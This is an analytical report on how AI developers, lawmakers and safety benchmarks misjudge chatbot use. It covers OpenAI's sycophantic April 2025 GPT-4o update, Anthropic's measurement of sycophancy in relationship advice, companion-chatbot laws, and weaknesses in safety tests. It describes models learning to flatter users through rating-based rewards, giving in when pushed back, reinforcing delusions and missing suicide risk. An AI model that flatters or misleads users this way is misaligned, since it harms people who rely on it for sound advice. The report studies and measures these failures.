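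| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | Flattering an ordinary user was not the kind of harm they looked for |
| Small user trial | A few users tried the update, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage | These users liked it |

The safety tests were designed on the assumption that the main danger came from people trying to get something harmful out of the model. Someone might instead describe a quarrel with their husband and ask whether to leave him. If the model eagerly agrees that he is to blame, a test designed around attackers won't detect the problem.

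Accounts of the expert checks differ. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a specific warning and overruled it. But in trials, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

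### A training mistake and a mistake about use

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them, so the model learned to agree with users.

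This training mistake would have produced flattery whatever people used ChatGPT for, and it was the only mistake OpenAI described in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI described a second mistake, about how people used ChatGPT. People had started asking it for "deeply personal advice", which OpenAI "didn't see as much even a year ago", and at the time this "wasn't a primary focus". The company gave no figures, but the growth is plausible because non-work messages rose eightfold over the year to June 2025.

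The two mistakes need different remedies. Giving the thumbs-up signal less weight makes a model less flattering, but it doesn't show the developer how the model answers someone thinking of leaving a marriage. Testing the model on such questions would probably have revealed the flattery before release, but wouldn't have stopped the training from producing it.

Undoing the update didn't fully fix the first mistake either. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but The New York Times reports that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. OpenAI had no routine way to notice when the problem began because its release process didn't include a sycophancy test.

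By its own account, OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the release process. Its mistaken belief about personal use therefore came partly from who decided what to test, not simply from a lack of knowledge.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for everyone except subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Many users complained that this had broken their working routines, and others were grieving. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user wrote "4o wasn't just a tool for me" and said the model had helped with anxiety and depression. Within five days OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users.

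OpenAI's leaders gave several accounts of what they had misjudged. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, the company had assumed that nearly everyone would be happy to get a better model. Altman called it a mistake to remove models suddenly when users depended on them for their work. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath that OpenAI hadn't realized how many "power users" it had on its cheaper plans.

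Turley also said that the strength of people's attachment had surprised him, although Altman had just written that OpenAI had been tracking attachment closely for about a year. The two statements are compatible. Turley explained that the company had worried about people relying too much on ChatGPT as a product, but he was surprised by how strongly they felt about one particular model. A company that counts emotional conversations with ChatGPT could easily miss this, because the count would be the same whichever model people were attached to.

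OpenAI learned how its most committed users felt from what they wrote online. Usage figures didn't reveal the problem. Turley said ChatGPT was still growing in the days after the launch, and that such data might not adequately show how those users felt.

However, online posts are a poor guide to how many people feel the same way. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that 402 of 1,482 posts about the removal, or 27%, expressed an attachment such as companionship. Most of the posts expressed no such attachment, even though they came from people who cared enough to write.

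### New rules for personal conversations

Three days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI also announced there that ChatGPT should no longer give a verdict on questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and should help the person think the decision through. In September, OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen.

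Each of these rules depends on a new assumption about how people use chatbots. Break reminders suit someone who talks to ChatGPT for three hours at a stretch, but they may never reach someone who opens it for five minutes thirty times a day. The rule about breakups withholds what many people want, since asking the chatbot to decide was the most common personal request in the study by Cheng and colleagues. That may be a good reason for the rule, but it also means many users will push back.

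Because acute distress is rare, the switching rule will also affect many people who aren't in distress. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how some GPT-4o users objected to the switching itself, which became one of the grievances of Keep4o, a campaign to save the model.

OpenAI's tests were slower to change. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report for the August launch, said that emotional dependency was important but hard to measure, partly because it appeared to be rare. OpenAI had no standard test for it then. It later built one, and according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), only 51% of responses from the August 15 version of the default model were acceptable, compared with 98% from the version released on October 3. OpenAI had deliberately filled the test with cases its existing models handled badly, so the 51% doesn't measure how often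 ordinary emotional conversations went wrong. But it does show a serious weakness that OpenAI hadn't measured before release, three months after it had promised to take personal advice more seriously.

### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that it had improved the personality of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

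That 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. It may understate GPT-4o's use among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users, and most people couldn't. If 5% of users paid, and the 0.1% was a share of all users, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so every day. The figure is good evidence that few people still used the model, but it doesn't measure how much losing it would matter to them.

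Altman had promised in August to give "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), but users got 15 days' notice. Software developers who pay to build on OpenAI's models get at least six months' notice for generally available ones, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Companies need time to test and replace a component, but OpenAI had learned in August that some ordinary users needed time too.

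GPT-4o has lasted longer in other companies' software. OpenAI shut off the oldest version there in October 2026 and will shut off the rest on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October, and by then one supporter was asking OpenAI to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that people could run it themselves, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

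In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The records could show whether the company knew more about personal use in early 2025 than it has said publicly.

### A model changed by usage data

A year later, Anthropic instead looked for a weakness in real conversations and then trained its models to correct it. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then identified 37,657 conversations, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

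A second classifier judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for example by giving undeserved praise or abandoning its position when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations. They made up 12% of the guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

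As a share of everything people did with Claude, the problem was tiny:

**6% × 12% × 25% = 0.18%**

Sycophantic conversations about relationships made up fewer than one in 500 of all conversations. An average over all conversations would have hidden the problem. Anthropic found it only because it first separated out the conversations about personal guidance and then divided those by topic.

Anthropic's explanation for the high rate is less convincing than the rate itself. It says people pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in other areas, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback raises sycophancy by nine percentage points, six points more pushback would raise the overall rate by only about half a point. Most of the gap between 25% and 9% must have another cause. Anthropic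 also mentions that Claude gets only one side of the story, which may matter more, or pushback may have a much stronger effect in relationship conversations.

To train its next models, Anthropic wrote artificial relationship conversations that reproduced the ways people had pushed back. The model being trained gave two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic then tested the finished models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if the earlier replies were its own, which makes it harder for the model to change course. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in other areas, although the new training conversations were all about relationships.

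The test used only difficult conversations that users had sent in as feedback, so its results don't show that the rate in ordinary use fell from 25% to 12.5%. If Anthropic picked some of these conversations because Opus 4.6 had failed in them, the selection would also favor the newer model. Claude did the grading in both training and testing, so Opus 4.7 may partly have learned to give responses that Claude grades highly. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the models.

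These two cases don't establish that Anthropic understood its users better than OpenAI did, because Anthropic did its study a year after OpenAI's public failure and already knew what to look for. The companies also measured sycophancy differently, so their figures don't show which chatbot flatters people more.

Comparing OpenAI's own models is more informative. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses to conversations resembling real use for sycophancy and used the scores in training. In an early trial, sycophantic responses were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new scoring may not explain the whole drop. But OpenAI had conversations like these long before April 2025 and only later decided to measure sycophancy in them.

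### Why having the data isn't enough

Companies learn from conversation records only about the things they decide to look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress, according to The New York Times. OpenAI later began looking for distress too, but the process it described still starts with defining a problem before measuring it. Anthropic also took its nine areas of guidance from earlier research. Those areas covered 98% of the guidance conversations, so choosing them in advance probably left little out, but someone still had to decide that personal guidance was worth studying.

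Commercial questions tend to get attention first. OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, but it didn't study users' emotional attachment, a possible reason they kept coming back, until the autumn of 2024. One company's history is weak evidence of a general pattern, and visits are much easier to count than attachment.

User ratings can be worse than no data, because they can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose that 6% of conversations ask for personal advice, and that a developer tests an update that makes the advice more flattering and less sound:

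| | Approval of personal advice (6%) | Approval of everything else (94%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70% | 80% | 79.4% |
| After it, if people enjoy the flattery | 85% | 80% | 80.3% |
| After it, if people dislike the flattery but other answers improve slightly | 55% | 81% | 79.4% |

If people enjoy being flattered, flattery raises the score even when it makes the advice worse. If they hate it, a one-point gain on all other uses still cancels out a 15-point fall on personal advice. Breaking the ratings down by use would reveal that fall, but it wouldn't stop flattery from raising the score, since people rate an answer before they find out whether the advice was good.

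Return visits are just as ambiguous. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people got what they came for, but that it also tracked whether they returned, because that showed ChatGPT was useful. A person may return every day because the chatbot is useful, or because they have stopped talking to anyone else. Yet The New York Times reports that in October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

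### Uses that appear only after release

Developers reply that they can't foresee everything. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that "we can't predict every issue" and that real-world use helps it spot problems its tests miss. Turley said he had never worked on a product that a company learns so much about after launch.

This argument is strong for rare reactions. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people a week, too few to tell whether an update had made them worse. Among 800 million users, there would be 560,000.

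The argument is much weaker for personal advice and attachment, which OpenAI had seen before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and some Replika users said they needed their chatbots to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told The New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Sycophancy was also known before ChatGPT, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI may not have known how quickly personal use would grow, but it could still have included a few hundred personal questions in its tests.

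If some problems appear only after release, developers also have to look for them then, which OpenAI wasn't doing for distress in April 2025. It has since tried to find more problems before release. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which simulated users hold long conversations involving mental health, self-harm or emotional reliance, though these tests cover only what their designers thought of. In September 2026, OpenAI reported testing GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests taken from real use. These can include requests that no designer imagined, but only if someone has already tried them on an earlier model.

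## How laws and regulators define chatbot uses

Legislators and regulators usually can't see the conversation records of the chatbots they write rules for. No published survey appears to have asked them what they believe people use chatbots for, so their assumptions have to be inferred from legal texts, official reports and hearings. These sources are weaker evidence than a survey would be, because the wording of a law is often a compromise between people with different ideas about chatbot users.

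Some officials have admitted they were surprised. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that groomed children or encouraged suicide. They called these conversations "more widespread and far more graphic than any of us would have imagined", according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill. The letter's examples came from parents, whose reports can show that such conversations happen but not how common they are.

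### Rules based on a product's stated purpose

The European Union's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that falls outside the intended purpose but that a provider could expect from ordinary human behavior.

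Suppose a company offers a chatbot as an assistant for writing, research and everyday questions. The chatbot has 500 million users, and 50 million of them also talk to it about depression or anxiety as they would to a counselor. Another company's app, sold as a treatment for depression, has 1 million users.

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or grading exams, or because it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Counseling isn't on the list. The depression app would probably qualify as such a device, but the general-purpose chatbot would not, because its developer doesn't claim that it treats anything. The strictest duties would then protect 1 million of the 51 million people who use these two products for counseling, or about 2%.

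Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse when they assess risks, but such misuse doesn't make a system high-risk. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot still has some other duties under the Act. For example, it must make sure people know they are talking to an AI, and it may not exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. These duties don't depend on how many people use the chatbot for counseling.

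American law has a similar test. A product can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intent from the product's advertising, design and the way the company sells it, even if the company disclaims that intent. If the company in the example ran advertisements about people overcoming depression with its chatbot, the FDA could conclude that the company intended the chatbot to treat depression.

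Usage data alone would be much weaker evidence of intent. Under FDA rules, a company isn't considered to intend a new use for a device already lawfully on the market merely because it knows health care providers use the device that way. The rule doesn't directly address people who turn to a chatbot on their own, but a developer would probably appeal to the same principle. Many emotional conversations would fall outside the test anyway, because comforting someone after a breakup, for example, isn't treating a disease.

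Purpose tests let a company know before launch which rules it must follow. A publisher doesn't become a health care provider because readers find comfort in its novels, and a software company could reasonably ask for the same treatment. But a chatbot, unlike a novel, replies to a person who mentions suicide. Purpose tests also give companies a reason to describe their products narrowly. Anthropic's statement that Claude isn't designed for emotional support would help it under such a test, even though its own study found people seeking that support.

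### Rules based on the type of product

Many American legislators have instead tried to define a type of product, the companion chatbot. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year, about half of which dealt specifically with companion chatbots. It sorted the definitions of companion chatbots into three main types, based on what a system can do, how it behaves, or what its developer designed or marketed it for.

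California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and now in force, is the model for definitions based on what a system can do. The act, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. Its operator must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

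The word "capable" means that a developer can't avoid these duties by saying its chatbot is meant for something else. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims likewise says a chatbot's purpose matters only if an exemption applies. The exemptions cover bots used "only" for customer service, productivity or technical assistance, along with some video-game characters and smart speakers.

California legislative committees have described companion chatbots differently. In June 2026, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026) called them "AI systems marketed specifically" to provide emotional support and simulate relationships. Two weeks later, the privacy committee wrote about the same bill that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". The privacy committee's reading fits the definition better, because the definition doesn't mention marketing. A legislator who relied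 on the judiciary committee's description might have thought the bill excluded the chatbots most teenagers use.

That bill, SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, became law on September 10, 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2026) amended the duties in SB 243 but not its definitions. According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), the new law limits how long minors can talk to these chatbots and requires operators to alert parents to threats of self-harm.

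The federal GUARD Act would go further and ban minors from using AI companions. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains both the original text and the one that replaced it. Originally, an AI companion was a chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The new definition covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction in either of two ways:

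- It persistently suggests affection for the user, or "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user".
- It has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

The bill thus shifted its focus from what developers intend to how chatbots behave. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* reported that in June the bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote, with no date set.

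Some states avoid having to identify companion bots by covering nearly all chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. All five take effect in 2027. Legislators can write such a definition without knowing who uses ChatGPT for company, but the duties they choose also need to make sense for people who use it for everyday tasks such as planning dinner.

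McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules so that some of their key products are exempt. According to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, several state bills contain an exception for web applications that could exempt popular Meta and Google chatbots. A law may therefore omit a popular chatbot because its developer lobbied for an exemption, not because legislators believed that nobody confides in it.

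### Testing the definitions on three cases

The table shows how each text, read plainly, applies to three teenagers: one who confides in ChatGPT, one who uses a companion app only for homework, and one who talks to a character in a video game. A court or regulator could interpret the texts differently. The table divides game characters into two kinds because how a text applies depends on what the characters can talk about.

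| Case | SB 243 | GUARD Act, original text | GUARD Act, new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT as a confidant | Probably covered | Unclear, depends on its design | Probably covered |
| Companion app for homework | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| Character that can discuss only the game | Exempt if it can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex | Exempt | Exempt |
| Character that can discuss anything | Covered if it can sustain a relationship | Unclear, depends on its design | Covered if it simulates a relationship or emotional interaction |

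The original GUARD Act might not have covered a teenager who confides in ChatGPT. OpenAI could have argued that it designed ChatGPT as a general assistant, although the California privacy committee notes that Sam Altman had promoted its ability to "act like a friend". The new text is much more likely to cover this teenager, because telling ChatGPT about problems at home is an emotional disclosure.

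But the new text doesn't make clear what would be off limits. If ChatGPT as a whole counts as an AI companion because it responds to some users' disclosures, minors couldn't use it at all. In Pew's survey, about four in five teenage chatbot users had never sought emotional support or advice from one, and they would lose access too. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad.

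On a narrower reading, OpenAI could offer minors a version of ChatGPT that doesn't simulate emotional interaction, and most of them could keep using it for homework. But the bill would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, so OpenAI would have good reason to make that version cautious. A teenager who mentioned suicidal thoughts might get a curt referral to a hotline, because a more sympathetic reply could look like emotional interaction.

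The teenager doing homework on a companion app loses little under SB 243. They would see a reminder every three hours, and the app would have a crisis protocol they don't need. The GUARD Act would shut them out of the app. That may still be reasonable, since the app's characters may start conversations about other things and plenty of other products help with homework. The same argument doesn't work for ChatGPT, which many teenagers would otherwise use.

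A broad definition can burden ordinary use through time limits. The version of SB 1119 that the privacy committee analyzed set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours per day, which only a parent could change. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, the time a student spends using it for a history essay counts toward those limits, just as time spent confiding in it does.

SB 243 exempts a game character only if it sticks to the game and can't discuss mental health or self-harm. A lonely player can still tell an exempt character about wanting to die, and the company has no duty under SB 243 to refer that player to a crisis line. The exemption is based on the assumption that people won't bring up a subject if the bot can't discuss it.

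The word "only" in the other exemptions causes a similar problem. A bank may deploy a chatbot for customer service, but a customer might talk to it for company. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that it can be unclear when a bot with several functions is still "used for customer service". If the exemption depends on why the bank deployed the bot, it is another purpose test. If it depends on what customers do, the bank would have to examine their conversations to find out whether it is exempt.

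### The usage figures that lawmakers cited

The GUARD Act's findings contain no figures about use. They state that AI companions are "increasingly being deployed" in products used by minors and refer to their "widespread availability". Both phrases describe supply, not how many children have tried a companion or use one regularly.

The California privacy committee wrote that roughly half of teenagers reported using companion chatbots, 24% at least weekly and 11% daily. Giving all three figures is better than giving only the largest, because the half probably includes teenagers who tried one once. If the half is 50%, fewer than half of the teenagers who had used a companion did so at least weekly, and about one in five did so daily.

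The figures came from a report by Minnesota's attorney general, and the committee didn't explain what that report counted as a companion. If the definition covered ChatGPT, the figures have the same flaw as Common Sense Media's 72%. The committee says ChatGPT can be a companion chatbot, which makes the figures harder to interpret, because under that definition a teenager can use a companion chatbot without seeking company.

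The committee also cited OpenAI's estimate that about 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users may show signs of psychosis or mania. The bill was about children in California, but the estimate covers users worldwide and doesn't give the number under 18.

Other lawmakers have relied on concerns or individual cases. The sponsor of the SAFE KIDS Act, a Senate bill introduced in June 2026, cited growing concern about children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). When the Judiciary Committee considered the GUARD Act, Senator Josh Hawley spoke about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using Character.AI. K-12 Dive reports that his mother had told senators chatbots manipulated and sexually groomed him.

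Unlike most surveys, cases like this can show legislators how a product might cause harm and which safeguards were missing. But they are a poor guide to how most people use chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum found that many bills closely follow the complaints in lawsuits against chatbot companies. People don't sue when a chatbot helps them with chemistry, so a legislator who learns about chatbots from lawsuits will probably overestimate how much chatbot use is emotional.

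### How regulators find out about actual use

Regulators can require companies to hand over records that researchers can only request. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, make money from engagement, enforce age limits and use what people say in conversations. It can issue such orders for a study without suspecting a company of breaking the law.

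The FTC's choice of companies suggests it didn't assume that people seek companionship only on companion apps, since OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI are best known for general-purpose chatbots. But Replika's developer wasn't among the seven, so the study may not cover people who use smaller companion apps.

The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings yet. Its earlier study of social media and video companies took almost four years from the orders to the report. If this one takes as long, the report will appear in 2029 and describe products that few people use by then. It could still fill a major gap if it broke down use by age, because OpenAI's public data exclude users who say they are under 18.

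From July 2027, California will require companies covered by SB 243 to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. One million referrals could mean a million people who each received one, or 50,000 who each received twenty. The count will also rise if a company gets better at detecting suicidal messages, even if users send no more of them. The law limits the report to this count and descriptions of the company's protocols, so a company can't include its number of users. Without that number, the state can't tell whether a product has many referrals because its users are unusually troubled or because it has a lot of users.

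The version of SB 1119 before the privacy committee would produce better evidence of how children use chatbots. It required companies to assess risks to children using "empirical data from actual use", so they could no longer rely on what they designed their chatbots to do. It also directed the state attorney general to give qualified researchers access to anonymized data from audits.

Lawsuits are another way to obtain records. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to gain users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading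 age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states are relying on consumer-protection laws. They therefore don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot. They can argue that OpenAI presented it as safe when it wasn't, whatever OpenAI intended people to use it for. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, nonetheless described ChatGPT as people's "fake friend", which suggests that she sees companionship as an important part of its use.

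The suits could reveal how much OpenAI knew about personal use, because each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other. But the states will look mainly for evidence of harm, and a settlement could keep most of the documents private. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. A court could therefore set rules for ChatGPT based on its worst conversations, without anyone having established how common those conversations are.

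### When a rare use justifies a rule

Legislators can justify regulating a use without showing that it is common. Suppose 100,000 teenagers use a chatbot for companionship and one in 1,000 of them comes to serious harm, while 5 million use it for homework and one in a million does. Companionship would then account for 100 cases of serious harm and homework for five, even though fifty times as many teenagers use it for homework. When the harm is a death, waiting several years for better data could also mean that more people die.

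Even so, the number of users affects which rule makes sense. Suppose officials know of 100 serious cases a year. If 100,000 teenagers use chatbots for companionship, the risk to each is one in 1,000, and restricting that use may be justified. If a million do, the risk is one in 10,000, and a ban would take companionship away from ten times as many teenagers to prevent the same 100 cases. Overestimating the number of users therefore makes this use look safer for each person than it is.

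The harm from being wrong also depends on the rule. A crisis protocol barely affects people who never need it, so it is easy to justify even if only one user in 10,000 does. A ban takes the product away from everyone who would have used it safely, including teenagers who have nobody else to talk to. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against blanket bans on similar grounds and favors parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

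Ambrose's approach works less well for harms that nobody has documented yet, since companies hold most of the evidence and have little reason to publish it. Connecticut's law offers one way around this. According to Tobey and colleagues, it forbids a company from offering minors a companion bot if the company could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. The state doesn't have to show that those interactions are common, or wait for them to hurt someone. But almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation is capable of saying something harmful, so unless courts read "capable" narrowly, the law could end up banning nearly all of them for minors.

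## How a wrong picture of use skews safety evaluations

Before releasing a model, developers run safety evaluations, which measure how often it behaves harmfully on a chosen set of prompts or conversations. The results depend on both the model and how the test's designers imagined people would use it. For instance, OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its April 2025 GPT-4o update because OpenAI designed them mainly to detect harm by malicious users.

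### Choices built into a test

Designers of safety tests decide which topics come up, who the users are, how long they talk and in which language. These decisions assume something about how people use chatbots, even when designers make them only for convenience. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Of these, 68% consist of single exchanges (one message and one reply), and 81% cover only kinds of harm that their designers had defined in advance. Only about a third document their blind spots.

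Tests that use single exchanges can't detect harm that builds up gradually. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Technological folie à deux* that short tests may not predict what happens in real conversations, which can last for days, giving a chatbot more time to adapt to a user's mistaken beliefs.

In December 2025, Anthropic published three kinds of test of how Claude responds to people who mention suicide or self-harm. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately:

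| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Simulated conversations of several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Real conversations begun by older models | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 looks almost as safe as its successors on single messages, but over several turns it failed in 44% of scenarios, about three times as often as Opus 4.5. Conversation length may not explain the whole difference, because the single-message and multi-turn tests also used different situations. The real conversations were especially hard because older models had sometimes already responded badly in them.

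*TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) tested three open-source mental health chatbots in two ways. When a message asked directly about suicide, the chatbots offered appropriate crisis resources at least 85% of the time. The researchers then had another model play a patient who only hinted at suicidal thoughts over several turns, with remarks such as "I wonder if anyone would notice if I was gone". All three chatbots missed the danger in some of these conversations. The researchers' software searched for conversations that went wrong, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

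The language of a test matters too. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, points out that people in different countries hint at despair differently and need different crisis lines. A Mexican user might write "ya no le veo sentido" ("I don't see the point anymore"), and the American crisis number, 988, would be little help to them. A test written only in English would not show how well a chatbot recognizes such hints or whether it suggests the right crisis line.

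### Adding up expected harm

The cost of leaving a use out of a test depends on how common the use is, how often the model fails at it and how bad those failures are:

**expected harm = sum over all uses of (share of use × failure rate × severity)**

A use's share is the fraction of all conversations devoted to it, and its failure rate is the fraction of those conversations in which the model fails. Its severity is the harm a typical failure does, relative to an ordinary failure, which counts as 1.

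Suppose that 98% of a chatbot's conversations are ordinary and 2% are emotional. The model fails in 1% of the ordinary conversations and 40% of the emotional ones, and an emotional failure is 50 times as severe. In a million conversations:

| Use | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures | Severity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980,000 | 1% | 9,800 | 1 | 9,800 |
| Emotional | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 | 50 | 400,000 |
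| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.78% | 17,800 | | 409,800 |

A test without emotional conversations would give a failure rate of 1%, when the true rate is 1.78%. It would also miss about 98% of the expected harm, which comes from emotional use.

The severity of 50 is the hardest number to justify, because there is no obvious way to compare a bad reply to a suicidal person with a bug in a spreadsheet formula. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Emotional use would still cause 89% of the harm with a severity of 10, and 45% if all failures were equally severe.

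Most benchmarks make no such comparison. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or solely on the share of responses that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels chosen.

### Reweighting a test

The conversations in a test don't need to match the real mix of uses, and a representative sample is often a poor choice. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the example would include about 20 emotional ones. If the model failed in eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on emotional use would run from 19% to 64%.

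Rarer problems might not appear in such a sample. The Decoder reports that an Anthropic study found a severe potential to distort the user's perception of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations. A random sample of 1,000 would have a 46% chance of containing no such conversations.

Designers can instead include extra examples of a rare use and correct for this afterward, which is called reweighting. Suppose a test has 500 ordinary and 500 emotional conversations. The model fails in 20.5% of them, but this figure is meaningless as an estimate of failures in real use. Multiplying each use's failure rate by its real share of conversations gives a better estimate:

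**0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% = 1.78%**

To estimate expected harm as precisely as possible, the designers should include even more emotional conversations. According to a standard formula from survey statistics, the number of test conversations for each use should be proportional to share × severity × √(*f* × (1 − *f*)), where *f* is the failure rate. In the example, emotional conversations should make up about 83% of the test, though they are only 2% of use.

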